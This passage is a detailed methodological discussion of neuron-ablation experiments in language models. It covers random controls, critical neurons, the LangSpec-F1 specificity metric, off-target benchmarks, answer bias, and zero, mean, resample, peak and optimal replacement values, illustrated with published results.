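Removing any neurons does some harm, so each entry in the damage matrix subtracts the loss caused by removing a random set of the same size. The harm can grow abruptly with the number removed. When Zhou and colleagues zeroed a random 10% of the neurons in their six mixture-of-experts models, the damage was modest. When they zeroed a random 25%, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored under 1% on two programming benchmarks and on the competition problems in MATH-500, compared with between 87% and 96% on all three when intact. A candidate set of that size could therefore wipe out the model's ability to code without containing any neuron specific to code. Removing the same share did far less damage to two newer Qwen models, so each model needs its own random control.

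A random control set needs the same number of neurons as the candidate set in each layer, not just in total. If most of the candidates are in the first few layers and the random neurons come from all layers, the comparison mixes the effect of the domain with the effect of depth. Zhou and colleagues meet this requirement automatically, because their domain sets and random sets both take 10% of the neurons in every layer. Le and Li draw their random neurons from the same types of module as their candidates.

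Mixture-of-experts models also need a random set that matches the domain set's number of neurons in each expert. At a selection rate of 12.5%, a tenth of the experts held 36–62% of a domain's selected neurons, depending on the model, and the router tends to send that domain's text to those experts. Ablating a domain set therefore probably removes much more than 10% of the neurons used on the domain's tokens, while ablating a random set removes about 10%. Zhou and colleagues use a baseline that keeps the number of neurons in each expert fixed when they compare the overlap between sets, but they don't use it for the ablations, where it would make a stricter control.

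A candidate set can also do more damage than a random set because its neurons are more active. Most neurons contribute little at any given position, so a random set consists largely of neurons whose removal has little effect, whereas selection methods often favour active ones. In *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) zeroed up to 1,000 neurons in three models of about 70 billion parameters. They found that removing the most active neurons raised perplexity faster than removing random ones, though they hadn't chosen the neurons for any domain.

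One can control for this by sorting each layer's remaining neurons into bands by typical contribution (activation size times the length of the output vector) and replacing each candidate with a random neuron from the same band. If activation is measured on the target domain's text, the control neurons are as active on the target as the candidates but less selective, which makes this a demanding test of whether selectivity matters. This choice can also push the off-target entries of the damage matrix below zero, because the control neurons are likely to be active in other domains too.

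The mixture-of-experts results are strong when the control is random neurons matched by number and layer. Each of the six models was tested on 16 pairings of a domain set with a matching task. In 94 of the 96 cases, the model scored lower without the domain's neurons than without random ones. The two exceptions are both medical scores in one model, and were caused by a change in how it answered. Zhou and colleagues also compare their domain sets with the 10% of neurons that their method ranks as least important. This comparison favors the domain sets because those neurons were chosen for being dispensable.

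### Neurons that every input needs

Even a well-matched random set can miss the neurons whose loss does the most general damage. Qin and colleagues searched 21 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, for the smallest set of neurons whose loss cripples the whole model. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. Then they zeroed neurons cumulatively, one at a time from the top of the ranking, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

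The sets contained between 3 and 45 neurons. In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.2 to about 22,400, an increase of 7.7 nats per token. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three neurons raised it by more than 20 orders of magnitude. After ablation, three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks tested, which included graduate-level science, programming and simple factual questions.

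If a "medical" candidate set happened to contain all three of those neurons, removing it would reduce medical accuracy to zero. A random set would almost certainly do much less damage, because a random 1% of all neurons has only about a one in a million chance (0.01³) of including all three. The result would look like very strong evidence for medical neurons, and more random draws would only make it look stronger. An experimenter would have to test other domains to discover the mistake, or exclude such neurons beforehand to avoid it.

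Checking candidates one at a time doesn't work either. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical neurons and a perplexity of 17.9 when intact. Removing any one of the four left perplexity at 18.5 or lower, and removing any three left it below 25. Removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. The model can apparently compensate as long as one of the four remains.

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar "keystone neurons" with a method that is easier to build into a domain study. They gave a model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, code and mathematics in another language, and averaged the size of every neuron's activation over the response. Within each part of each layer, they listed the most active neurons for each prompt and kept only those on all four lists. They then ranked these neurons and zeroed a growing share of them until the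 model failed.

Ablating 30 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy to zero on all four kinds of task. In most models, the keystone set was less than 0.2% of all neurons. Random sets of the same size usually had little effect, and neither much larger random sets nor neurons with large norms reproduced the collapse. The method is also fairly stable, since the sets Ji and colleagues found using five different groups of prompts overlapped by 74–97%, depending on the model.

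Both studies use "neuron" more broadly than most domain research does. Ji and colleagues include the attention part of each layer. Most of the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found are in the step that maps the feed-forward block's hidden layer back to the residual stream, so they are probably coordinates of the block's output. A list of feed-forward neurons wouldn't include those units, but each output coordinate is a sum over the layer's neurons, so removing the neurons that contribute to it would also disturb it. Removing units in the hidden layer can also cause general damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing the 1,000 most sensitive hidden-layer units, which were chosen without reference to any domain, raised perplexity from 13.5 to 498.

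An experimenter should score every neuron on all the domains and on some general text, and drop those that rank near the top everywhere before choosing candidates. Armstrong and colleagues did a simple version of this by excluding the 0.1% most active neurons. It also helps to ablate the excluded neurons separately as a set, and to report the damage matrix with and without them, since otherwise a reader can't tell how much of the specificity comes from the exclusion rule.

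### What LangSpec-F1 measures

LangSpec-F1 is the combined score that Le and Li use, the harmonic mean of precision, $P$ (for specificity), and recall, $R$ (for necessity). It stays low if either one is low. Let $\Delta_t$ be the fall in accuracy on the target language and $\Delta_{\text{off}}$ the largest fall in any other language, with rises counted as zero. If $A_t$ is the intact model's accuracy on the target, then

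$$P = \frac{\Delta_t}{\Delta_t + \Delta_{\text{off}}},\qquad R = \frac{\Delta_t}{A_t},\qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

(A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.)

These are accuracies in percent for Llama-2-7B on a multiple-choice benchmark in each language, with candidates selected either by Le and Li's method, CRANE, or by activation entropy:

| Set removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
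|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.79 | 34.70 | 37.22 | |
| Vietnamese, CRANE | 35.17 | 28.16 | 22.33 | 0.4747 |
| Vietnamese, random | 44.86 | 32.69 | 36.00 | 0.0603 |
| Chinese, CRANE | 43.66 | 33.14 | 33.44 | 0.0779 |
| Chinese, random | 43.75 | 31.65 | 36.00 | 0.1531 |
| Chinese, entropy | 45.89 | 34.10 | 37.78 | 0.0337 |

For CRANE's Vietnamese set, the target loss is 37.22 − 22.33 = 14.89 points. English lost 10.62 points and Chinese lost 6.54, so $\Delta_{\text{off}}$ is 10.62, the larger of the two. Precision is 14.89 / (14.89 + 10.62) = 0.584, and recall is 14.89 / 37.22 = 0.400. Their harmonic mean is 2 × 0.584 × 0.400 / 0.984, which equals the published 0.4747 when calculated with unrounded values.

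The Vietnamese set has the highest score in the table, but it is only moderately specific to Vietnamese. Compared with removing random neurons, removing the set lowers scores by 13.7 points for Vietnamese, 9.7 for English and 4.5 for Chinese. Compared with the intact model, it lowers the English score by 10.6 points, nearly as much as removing CRANE's own English set does (11.0). This may be because both sets contain neurons that serve several languages, which Le and Li don't exclude separately.

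The benchmarks also leave different amounts of room to fall. All three have four answer options, so guessing scores about 25%. A fairer comparison expresses each loss as a share of the accuracy above guessing:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{candidate}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{guess}}}$$

$A_{\text{random}}$ and $A_{\text{candidate}}$ are the accuracies after removing the random set and the candidate set. By this measure, the model lost all of its ability on the Vietnamese benchmark, 59% in Chinese and 49% in English. Chinese now has the worst off-target damage, and the candidate set still looks more important to Vietnamese than to the other two languages.

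The entropy-selected sets, which all scored close to zero, show the main advantage of combining precision and recall. The Chinese set has a precision of 1 because accuracy in the other two languages rose slightly, which counts as no loss. But Chinese accuracy fell by only about eight questions, so the precision is meaningless, and low recall keeps the combined score at 0.034.

Removing random neurons lowered the Chinese score by 3.05 points, about twice the 1.56-point drop from removing CRANE's Chinese neurons. Removing CRANE's Chinese neurons also lowered the Vietnamese score by 3.78 points. So this benchmark provides no evidence that CRANE found neurons especially necessary for Chinese, let alone specific to it. This result contradicts Le and Li's claim that CRANE beats random selection in every setting.

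The comparison shows how high a score can arise by chance. The random set, which nobody selected for Chinese, had a precision of 0.60, slightly above the 0.58 of CRANE's best set. A LangSpec-F1 score of 0.1 or 0.15 is therefore very weak evidence of language specificity unless many random sets score lower. The comparison does not show that the random neurons were the real Chinese neurons, because the two Chinese scores differ by 1.5 points, or about 20 questions, which is within sampling error.

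Removing random neurons had an even larger effect in a test of open-ended answers, which GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10. The average English grade fell from 3.23 to 1.64 without CRANE's English neurons, and to 2.10 without random ones, so about 70% of the first drop could have come from removing that many neurons of any kind. CRANE's Chinese set did better here than on the multiple-choice exam, and clearly better than the random set, so the failure for Chinese may be partly due to the benchmark.

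A single score can also hide an improvement in specificity. Le and Li took the Vietnamese neurons they had found in the base model and removed them from the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Vietnamese accuracy fell by 12.0 points, English by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2. Precision rose from 0.58 to 0.80, so the set had become much more specific, though there was no random control on the chat model. LangSpec-F1 still fell to 0.43 because recall dropped from 0.40 to 0.30. Reporting precision and recall separately would show both changes.

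### Unrelated domains and general benchmarks

An experimenter needs two kinds of off-target test. Tests on neighbouring domains, such as biology for a set of chemistry neurons, show how narrow the set's label can be. Tests on distant domains and general abilities show whether the model still works after ablation.

Zhou and colleagues had nine domain sets and nine tasks, so they could have reported 81 combinations per model. They report only 16 results, all for matching sets and tasks, so we don't know how much ablating each set damages the other tasks.

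Their selection statistics give some reason for concern about overlap between the sets. When they selected 6.25% of neurons for each set, only 28–40% of a set's neurons, depending on the model, were in no other set, and at 12.5% only 19–25% were. The ablations used 10%, so most of the neurons removed for one set were probably also in at least one other. Some of this overlap is harmless because it is within a domain. Medicine, for instance, has two sets, one for each question format. But code has only one set, so any neurons it shares are shared with other domains.

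Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) ran the missing kind of test in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*. They looked for neurons that help a model answer questions about everyday life, whichever of 16 countries the question is about. They scored each attention and feed-forward neuron by multiplying its activation by how sensitive the correct answer's probability is to that activation, which approximates the effect of removing the neuron.

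The neuron selection included two controls. The first subtracted each neuron's score on a version of the questions with only the answer options and instructions left, to remove neurons that help with the task format. The second removed the top 1% of neurons on a reading task, in which short passages mention two countries and the answer to each question is one of them. A model can answer these questions without knowing anything about either country. The final sets contained between 4,268 and 14,273 neurons, under 1% of each model's total.

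Here are the losses in percentage points relative to random removal, averaged over ten random sets. BLEnD and CulturalBench test cultural knowledge, and NormAd tests etiquette. CommonsenseQA is a general benchmark. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in MRPC, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | CommonsenseQA | QNLI | MRPC |
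|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.6 | 15.3 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22.2 | 8.6 | 4.9 | −0.9 | −3.3 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.6 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 5.6 | −4.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6 | 30.3 | 6.2 | 20.9 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4 | 28.2 | 19.2 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| Falcon3-10B | 22.2 | 14.3 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

Ablation damaged cultural knowledge far more than anything else in five of the models, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 20.9 points on CommonsenseQA, not much less than the 25.6 it lost on BLEnD. Without the general benchmarks, Llama's result would have looked as good as the others.

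As a share of accuracy above guessing, all six models lost more on etiquette (NormAd) than on common sense (CommonsenseQA). The raw losses in the etiquette column look small, and in three models they are smaller than the losses on CommonsenseQA. But NormAd has three options and the models start only 10 to 25 points above guessing, while CommonsenseQA has five options and leaves much more room for accuracy to fall.

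The general group of benchmarks also includes some cultural content. One CommonsenseQA question asks in which island country ferrets are popular, and Yamamoto and colleagues think such questions explain the moderate fall in that benchmark's score. Rescoring it without them would test this explanation. The passages about two countries are a cleaner control. Accuracy on new passages of this kind stayed close to 100% after the ablation, so the models could still read a text and answer a question about it.

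The same study also looked for neurons tied to single countries. Removing the neurons tied to Mexico hurt performance most on questions about Mexico in nearly every model, and questions about Spain were the second most affected on average. Comparing Mexico only with an unrelated country would not have revealed this overlap.

A general benchmark is only useful here if its score falls when the model is damaged. When Zhou and colleagues removed the least important half of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, fell by at most three points. A steady WinoGrande score would therefore be weak evidence that the model was unharmed.

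Loss alone can also miss general damage. When Ji and colleagues removed 126 keystone neurons from Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell to zero on every benchmark, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, a loss increase of 0.22 nats. Removing random neurons raised perplexity to 17.2. An experimenter who measured only perplexity could have taken the damage for a mild side effect. Both perplexity and benchmark accuracy are needed to show that a model can still predict text and answer questions.

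### Question format and favourite answers

Neurons that seem specific to a domain can instead serve the format of its test questions. Zhou and colleagues used two Chinese benchmarks, both multiple-choice exams. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the neurons selected from Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy on one exam from 84.4% to 37.4%, while removing those selected from ordinary Chinese text lowered it only to 76.8%. Both sets are "Chinese neurons", but an experimenter who had only one set would reach a very different conclusion from one who had only the other.

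The gap was similar in Qwen3.6 and smaller in GLM-4.7-Flash. In the other three models, ablating either set lowered scores on both exams to about 24–30%, near guessing. Content seems to affect which neurons are selected more than format does. Averaged over the six models and four selection rates, two multiple-choice sets with different content share about 21% of their neurons, compared with 35% for sets with the same content in different formats.

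To separate the effects of language and format, one would ablate the Chinese multiple-choice neurons and test the model on English multiple-choice questions and free-form Chinese. If performance fell as much on English exams as on Chinese ones, the neurons would mainly serve the multiple-choice format. The matrix lacks these results, among others.

A model's bias towards one answer can also make accuracy misleading. Before ablation, Qwen1.5-MoE answered "maybe" to nearly every question on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. Its score improved when the medical neurons selected from multiple-choice questions were removed, and also when the set selected from free text was removed. Without the free-text set, it answered "no" to 481 of the 500 questions. Neither ablated version correctly answered any of the 55 questions whose answer was "maybe", and answering "yes" to every question would have scored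 55.2%.

Zhou and colleagues leave this model's results out of their conclusion about medicine, but the same suspicion applies to the other five models. Their PubMedQA accuracy fell by between 4.8 and 38.0 points, ending below 55.2% in nine of the ten cases. Such a score could result from lost medical knowledge or from a new preference for answering "no". Distinguishing the two requires counting how often the model gives each answer before and after the ablation. In multiple-choice exams, where a model may come to prefer a letter, shuffling the options helps.

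### Set sizes, fresh text and repeated draws

Results for one set size can mislead, so it is better to plot the target and off-target losses as the set grows. Yamamoto and colleagues did this in Gemma-3-12B. As they removed more feed-forward neurons, up to the top 1%, scores on cultural benchmarks fell steeply while QNLI and MRPC scores held steady. Beyond 1%, the cultural scores fell more slowly and roughly in parallel with QNLI and CommonsenseQA, so the extra neurons were no longer specific to culture. The researchers therefore set their cutoff at 1%. They based this choice partly on benchmarks they also used for the final results, but they did not use the other five models to make it, so those models provide a fairer test.

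The weakest test on fresh text uses new documents from the same dataset, and a stronger one changes the topic within the domain. Yamamoto and colleagues selected neurons with questions on food, work and sport, and the BLEnD losses in the table come from questions on education, family and holidays. CulturalBench is a still stronger test because other researchers wrote it.

Changing both the dataset and the format is an even stricter test. Zhou and colleagues identified one set of mathematics neurons using multiple-choice algebra and science questions, yet removing it still wiped out the models' accuracy on GSM8K's free-form word problems. This rules out a narrow dependence on one dataset, but the set could still contain neurons that the model needs for everything, since the damage from removing those carries over to new text most reliably.

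Random ablations need to be repeated with different sets of neurons because a single set can be unrepresentative. Ji and colleagues removed 126 random neurons from Qwen3-8B as a control. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed at 82%, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 94.2% to 63.8%. A candidate set that lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 30 points would seem no more damaging than this random set, but much more damaging than one that had little effect.

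The ten random draws in Yamamoto and colleagues show the same thing. For Gemma-3-27B, the random sets left CulturalBench at 78.3% on average, three points below the intact model, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. QNLI averaged 87.6% with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. The averages are close to the intact scores but the spreads are wide, which would fit nine nearly harmless draws and one very harmful one. In this model, the 8.6-point loss on CulturalBench wasn't statistically significant, while the loss on BLEnD was.

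A simple way to use repeated draws is to count how many random sets do at least as much damage as the candidate set. If $b$ of $m$ random sets do, then

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{m + 1}$$

is the probability of ranking at least that high if the candidate set were just another random draw. With ten draws, the smallest possible value is 1/11, or about 0.09. At least 19 draws are necessary to reach 0.05. Yamamoto and colleagues use another method, which resamples the results 2,000 times. They call a loss significant only if it holds up both against the average of the ten random sets and against a single one picked at random.

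A test of specificity should measure the target loss minus the largest off-target loss, after subtracting the random result from each, and report an interval for that difference. An experimenter can estimate this interval by resampling the questions and the random sets many times and recomputing the whole row of the damage matrix each time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss on BLEnD is more than 25 points, but the difference between BLEnD and CommonsenseQA is only 4.7 points.

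## What to put in place of a neuron's activation

To ablate a neuron, an experimenter replaces its activation with another value. Most of the experiments described so far used zero, which is simple and requires no extra data. But a neuron's usual activation can be far from zero, in which case zeroing it removes more than its response to the domain. Other replacements avoid this problem, but each has different drawbacks.

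Let $a_i(x)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, and $\tilde a_i$ the value that replaces it. Replacing a set $S$ of neurons in one layer changes the output of that layer's feed-forward block by

$$\sum_{i \in S} \big(\tilde a_i - a_i(x)\big)\, w_{\text{out},i}$$

So the further a replacement is from the activation the neuron would have had, the more it disturbs the model.

### Five replacements

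| Method | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | $\tilde a_i = 0$ |
| Mean | $\tilde a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_i(x_n)$, over the $N$ inputs of a reference corpus |
| Resample | $\tilde a_i = a_i(x')$, where $x'$ is another input drawn at random |
| Peak | $\tilde a_i$ = midpoint of the fullest bin in a histogram of the neuron's activations |
| Optimal | $\tilde a_i = \arg\min_c \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_{i \leftarrow c}(x),\, M(x)\big)$ |

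*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed peak ablation and compared it with the three methods above it in the table. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced optimal ablation. In the formula for optimal ablation, $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_{i \leftarrow c}(x)$ is the prediction with neuron $i$ fixed at $c$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart these two predictions are.

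Each of these replacements makes the neuron's value independent of the current text. Zero ablation also removes any constant amount that the neuron normally adds. Mean ablation keeps that amount and removes the variation around it. Peak ablation sets the neuron to its most common value, which can be quite different from its mean. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on nine tokens out of ten and at 10 on the tenth has a peak of 0 and a mean of 1, a value it never takes. Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the model's performance least.

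Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with one from unrelated text, so its values keep their usual spread. This changes the activation more, on average, than replacing it with the mean. If the activations have variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change is $\sigma^2$ with the mean and $2\sigma^2$ with an independent draw.

In gated models, setting the gate value to zero makes the whole activation zero, but setting it to its average leaves some information, because the activation still varies with the other factor, $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$. A complete mean ablation has to replace the whole activation with its average.

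### A worked example

Suppose a neuron's activation is usually near 2.0 and rises to 2.5 on medical text. Setting it to zero changes the activation by 2.5 on medical text, but only 0.5 of that carried information about medicine. Zeroing also changes the activation by about 2.0 on all other text. If later layers rely on the usual 2.0, the damage will appear in every column of the damage matrix, and a neuron whose activation rises only on medical text may look like a general one.

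*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes this by splitting an activation into a reference mean and a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the example, the reference is ordinary text, the mean is 2.0, and the deviation on medical text is 0.5.

Removing the constant part of an activation can severely damage a model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examines a few very large, nearly constant values in the residual stream. In one model, setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and left average accuracy on five benchmarks at 36.8%. Setting them to their means instead left accuracy at 68.9% and hardly changed perplexity. These values act as fixed biases, so the damage from zeroing them is not evidence that they carry information about the text.

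Mean ablation requires a reference corpus, and the choice of corpus changes what the ablation tests. For the example neuron, the average changes are:

| Replacement | Value | Change on medical text | Change on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Mean of medical text | 2.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Mean of other domains | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Mean of an equal mixture | 2.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

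Replacing the neuron's activation with its mean on medical text leaves the medical signal in place, so it tests only whether the neuron's variation within medicine matters, such as a higher value on drug names than on dosages. If the activation were 2.5 on every medical token, this ablation would not hurt the model's performance on medical text, even though the neuron detects medical text perfectly. It would also add a false medical signal to legal or historical text, and any damage there would count as off-target.

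The mean of the other domains is a better match for the claim that a neuron is specific to medicine. It removes the 0.5 on medical text and, on average, leaves the neuron where it was on everything else. A mixture falls somewhere in between, depending on its proportions. With one medical corpus and six others of equal size, the mean is 2.07, so the ablation removes most of the medical signal. (Experimenters can also substitute the average from one particular other language, which helps to separate a language from its vocabulary.)

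The choice of replacement value should matter less for neurons selected by activation entropy. These neurons are mostly inactive outside their own language, and the gate value of an inactive Swish neuron lies between about −0.28 and 0. Zero is therefore close to their usual gate value on other languages.

### Lost information and misleading signals

Li and Janson separate two ways in which a replacement can hurt a model. The first is deletion, where the model loses information it needed. The second, which they call spoofing, happens when the replacement gives later layers a misleading signal. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or it may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and behave unpredictably. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model needs the neuron's information.

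Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation never does more damage than any other replacement that ignores the current input. Let $g(c)$ be the expected loss when the neuron is fixed at $c$. A method that draws its replacement at random has an expected loss equal to the average of $g(c)$ over its draws, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum:

$$\min_c g(c) \le \mathbb{E}_c\,[g(c)]$$

Zero and mean ablation each replace the activation with a single constant $c$, so the same bound applies. The optimal constant carries no more information about the input than zero does, so any extra damage from using zero instead must come from misleading signals.

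The extra damage was large when Li and Janson tested attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model. They used sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling, and 33.0% as much as substituting the mean. So about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from lost information. The proportions could be quite different for single neurons, which are much smaller parts of the model.

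The best constant in optimal ablation depends on the text used to find it, which is a drawback when testing domains. A constant fitted on medical text alone can settle at 2.5 for the example neuron and hide the medical signal, as the medical mean does. Fitting it on a mixture of domains reduces this problem. The method also needs an optimisation run for each set of neurons. With thousands of neurons, the fitted constants amount to a new bias in every layer, which may repair some of the damage from ablation as well as avoiding misleading signals.

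Misleading signals also help to explain the large drops in accuracy in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which took its replacement values from the other prompt of each pair. The researchers call those values "actively misleading", and they repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with means and zeros. These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains:

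| Neurons removed | Alternative prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The drop is larger within the domain in all twelve comparisons, so the evidence for specificity doesn't depend on the misleading prompts. The evidence for necessity is much weaker without those prompts. Mean ablation of the physical-reasoning neurons lowers performance on other physical tasks by only 1.8 points.

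### Zero against the mean

Replacing activations with their mean doesn't always do less harm than setting them to zero. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed growing numbers of feature maps (groups of units that respond to the same pattern across an image) from networks trained to classify small photographs. Setting the maps to zero did significantly less harm than setting them to their means. Units in these networks can't go below zero, and many such units are off for most inputs. The mean may have done more harm because it could be a value that a unit rarely takes, like the mean of 1 in the earlier example, and using it would switch many units slightly on at once.

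In language models, the mean often has a small advantage over zero. When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Resampling lowered it to between 17.9% and 27.0%, but the resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so they were probably unlike the neurons' activations on normal text. The differences between the other methods may be small because most attention neurons have activations centred on zero. Pochinkov and colleagues avoided feed-forward neurons because their activation function is biased towards positive values, so the ranking may not apply to them.

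Zero and mean ablation can also agree closely just because the mean activations are near zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ablated the 1% of residual-stream coordinates that responded most to each of 67 English grammar patterns. In five of seven models, the damage from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988 or higher. The means in those models were within about 0.001 of zero, so both methods substituted nearly the same values. In GPT-2, where means were often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

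Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation changed the random controls more than the main result. With zero ablation, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found an average drop of 7.6 points for the selected units and 1.7 for random ones. With mean ablation, the drops were 7.9 and 5.8, so the excess over random removal fell from 5.9 points to 2.1. This may be because they replaced every ablated unit's activation with a single mean taken over all units in all layers. For a unit whose typical activation is unusual, that shared mean is no more natural than zero. Mean ablation needs a separate mean for each neuron, and the random neurons need to be ablated in the same way as the candidates.

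Some researchers prefer zero because its results are steadier. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation in models that score the quality of answers. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation of each of two groups of attention heads lowered a score from about 60 to about 50, so the scores barely distinguished the groups. These are practical reasons to use zero, but they don't show that zero ablation measures the right thing. It can separate two groups of heads simply because one group has a larger constant output.

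Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, argue that setting a language neuron's activation to zero doesn't truly deactivate it. They report that zeroing these neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo raised perplexity but barely affected the models' scores on tasks. Accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. But on XQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage, zeroing the neurons selected by entropy lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 9 to 33 points in all six combinations of model and language. For Hindi, setting each neuron to its 10th percentile did much less harm, lowering that share by only one or two points. Zero may be a poor substitute for a neuron's inactive state, but these scores don't show that zeroing has too little effect.

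### Circuit consistency and specificity

The most direct comparison for sets of feed-forward neurons comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, May 2026). Li and Subramani looked for circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a task, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, working out who receives an object, questions about coloured objects, and easy and hard science exams. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest estimated contribution, then kept those selected for at least half of the prompts. They measured damage on 200 other prompts per task.

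Few neurons recurred, with the shared set covering a median of about 4% of the neurons chosen for any one prompt, compared with 78–89% for attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. The shared neurons were still important to most tasks and were far more specific than the larger components.

Li and Subramani measure specificity as the accuracy a task loses without its own neurons, minus the average it loses without another task's neurons. For a single task, this compares values within a column of the damage matrix, not a row, but averaged over all tasks the two comparisons give the same figure. Their necessity score is the extra loss compared with a matched random set, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to select the neurons:

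| Selection method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Zero and mean ablation led to the same conclusion. Across all pairs of neuron set and task, the drops they caused had a correlation of 0.86 for EAP-IG and 0.80 for RelP. The correlation rose to between 0.91 and 0.98 when the researchers kept only neurons that recurred in at least 75% or 85% of prompts. The choice of replacement mattered more in some models than in others. In Llama-3.2-3B, with EAP-IG, the specificity gap was 19.9 points with zero ablation and 32.2 with mean ablation, while in Qwen3-4B it was about 44 points with either.

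The mean may have made neurons look more specific because of how they computed it. They averaged over altered prompts from the task under test, separately for each token position. When they removed the neurons for coloured objects and tested addition, those neurons took their typical values for addition prompts. Like the medical mean on medical text, this preserves whatever is constant across a task, including its template, so it should reduce off-target damage. It could also hide the damage from removing a task's own neurons, if those neurons mainly signal which task it is. Replacing their activations with a mean from the other five tasks would test for that.

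### Raising activations

Some experimenters increase activations instead of removing them, by multiplying them by a factor such as 2, adding a constant, or fixing them at a high value. Doubling has the same weakness as zeroing when a neuron has a high baseline. The example neuron would go from 2.5 to 5.0 on medical text and from 2.0 to 4.0 on other text, so most of the increase on medical text would come from the baseline. Doubling only the deviation from 2.0 would raise the activation to 3.0 on medical text and leave it at 2.0 on other text.

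*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* tested several ways of raising the activations of neurons selected by entropy, for 18 languages. One of the two most effective was to average a neuron's activation over each sentence in its language and fix the activation at the highest of those averages. The researchers gave models unfinished factual sentences in one language, raised the activations of neurons for another (the target language), and compared the probabilities of the answer in both languages. In about 92% of cases, the answer in the target language became more probable relative to the answer in the original language.

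That score counts any movement in the right direction, however small, so it doesn't mean that models answered in the target language 92% of the time. Zeroing the neurons also produced strange results. On Indonesian sentences, zeroing the English neurons moved the balance towards English in 84–100% of cases, depending on the model. Averaged over the target languages, zeroing moved it towards the target in about 41% of cases, while setting neurons to their 10th percentile did so in only 10–18%. If many of these neurons are slightly negative on Indonesian text, setting them to zero would raise them, which supports the suspicion that setting a neuron to zero doesn't always turn it off.

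The translation results are clearer evidence that the neurons can steer the output language. The researchers asked models to translate from English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. When the prompt didn't name the target language, raising the French neurons' activations in the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs model increased the score from 0.3 to 25.0. When the prompt asked for French, the score was already 30.5 and raising the activations lowered it to 29.1, so the earlier gain came from getting the model to write in French, not from making it better at translating.

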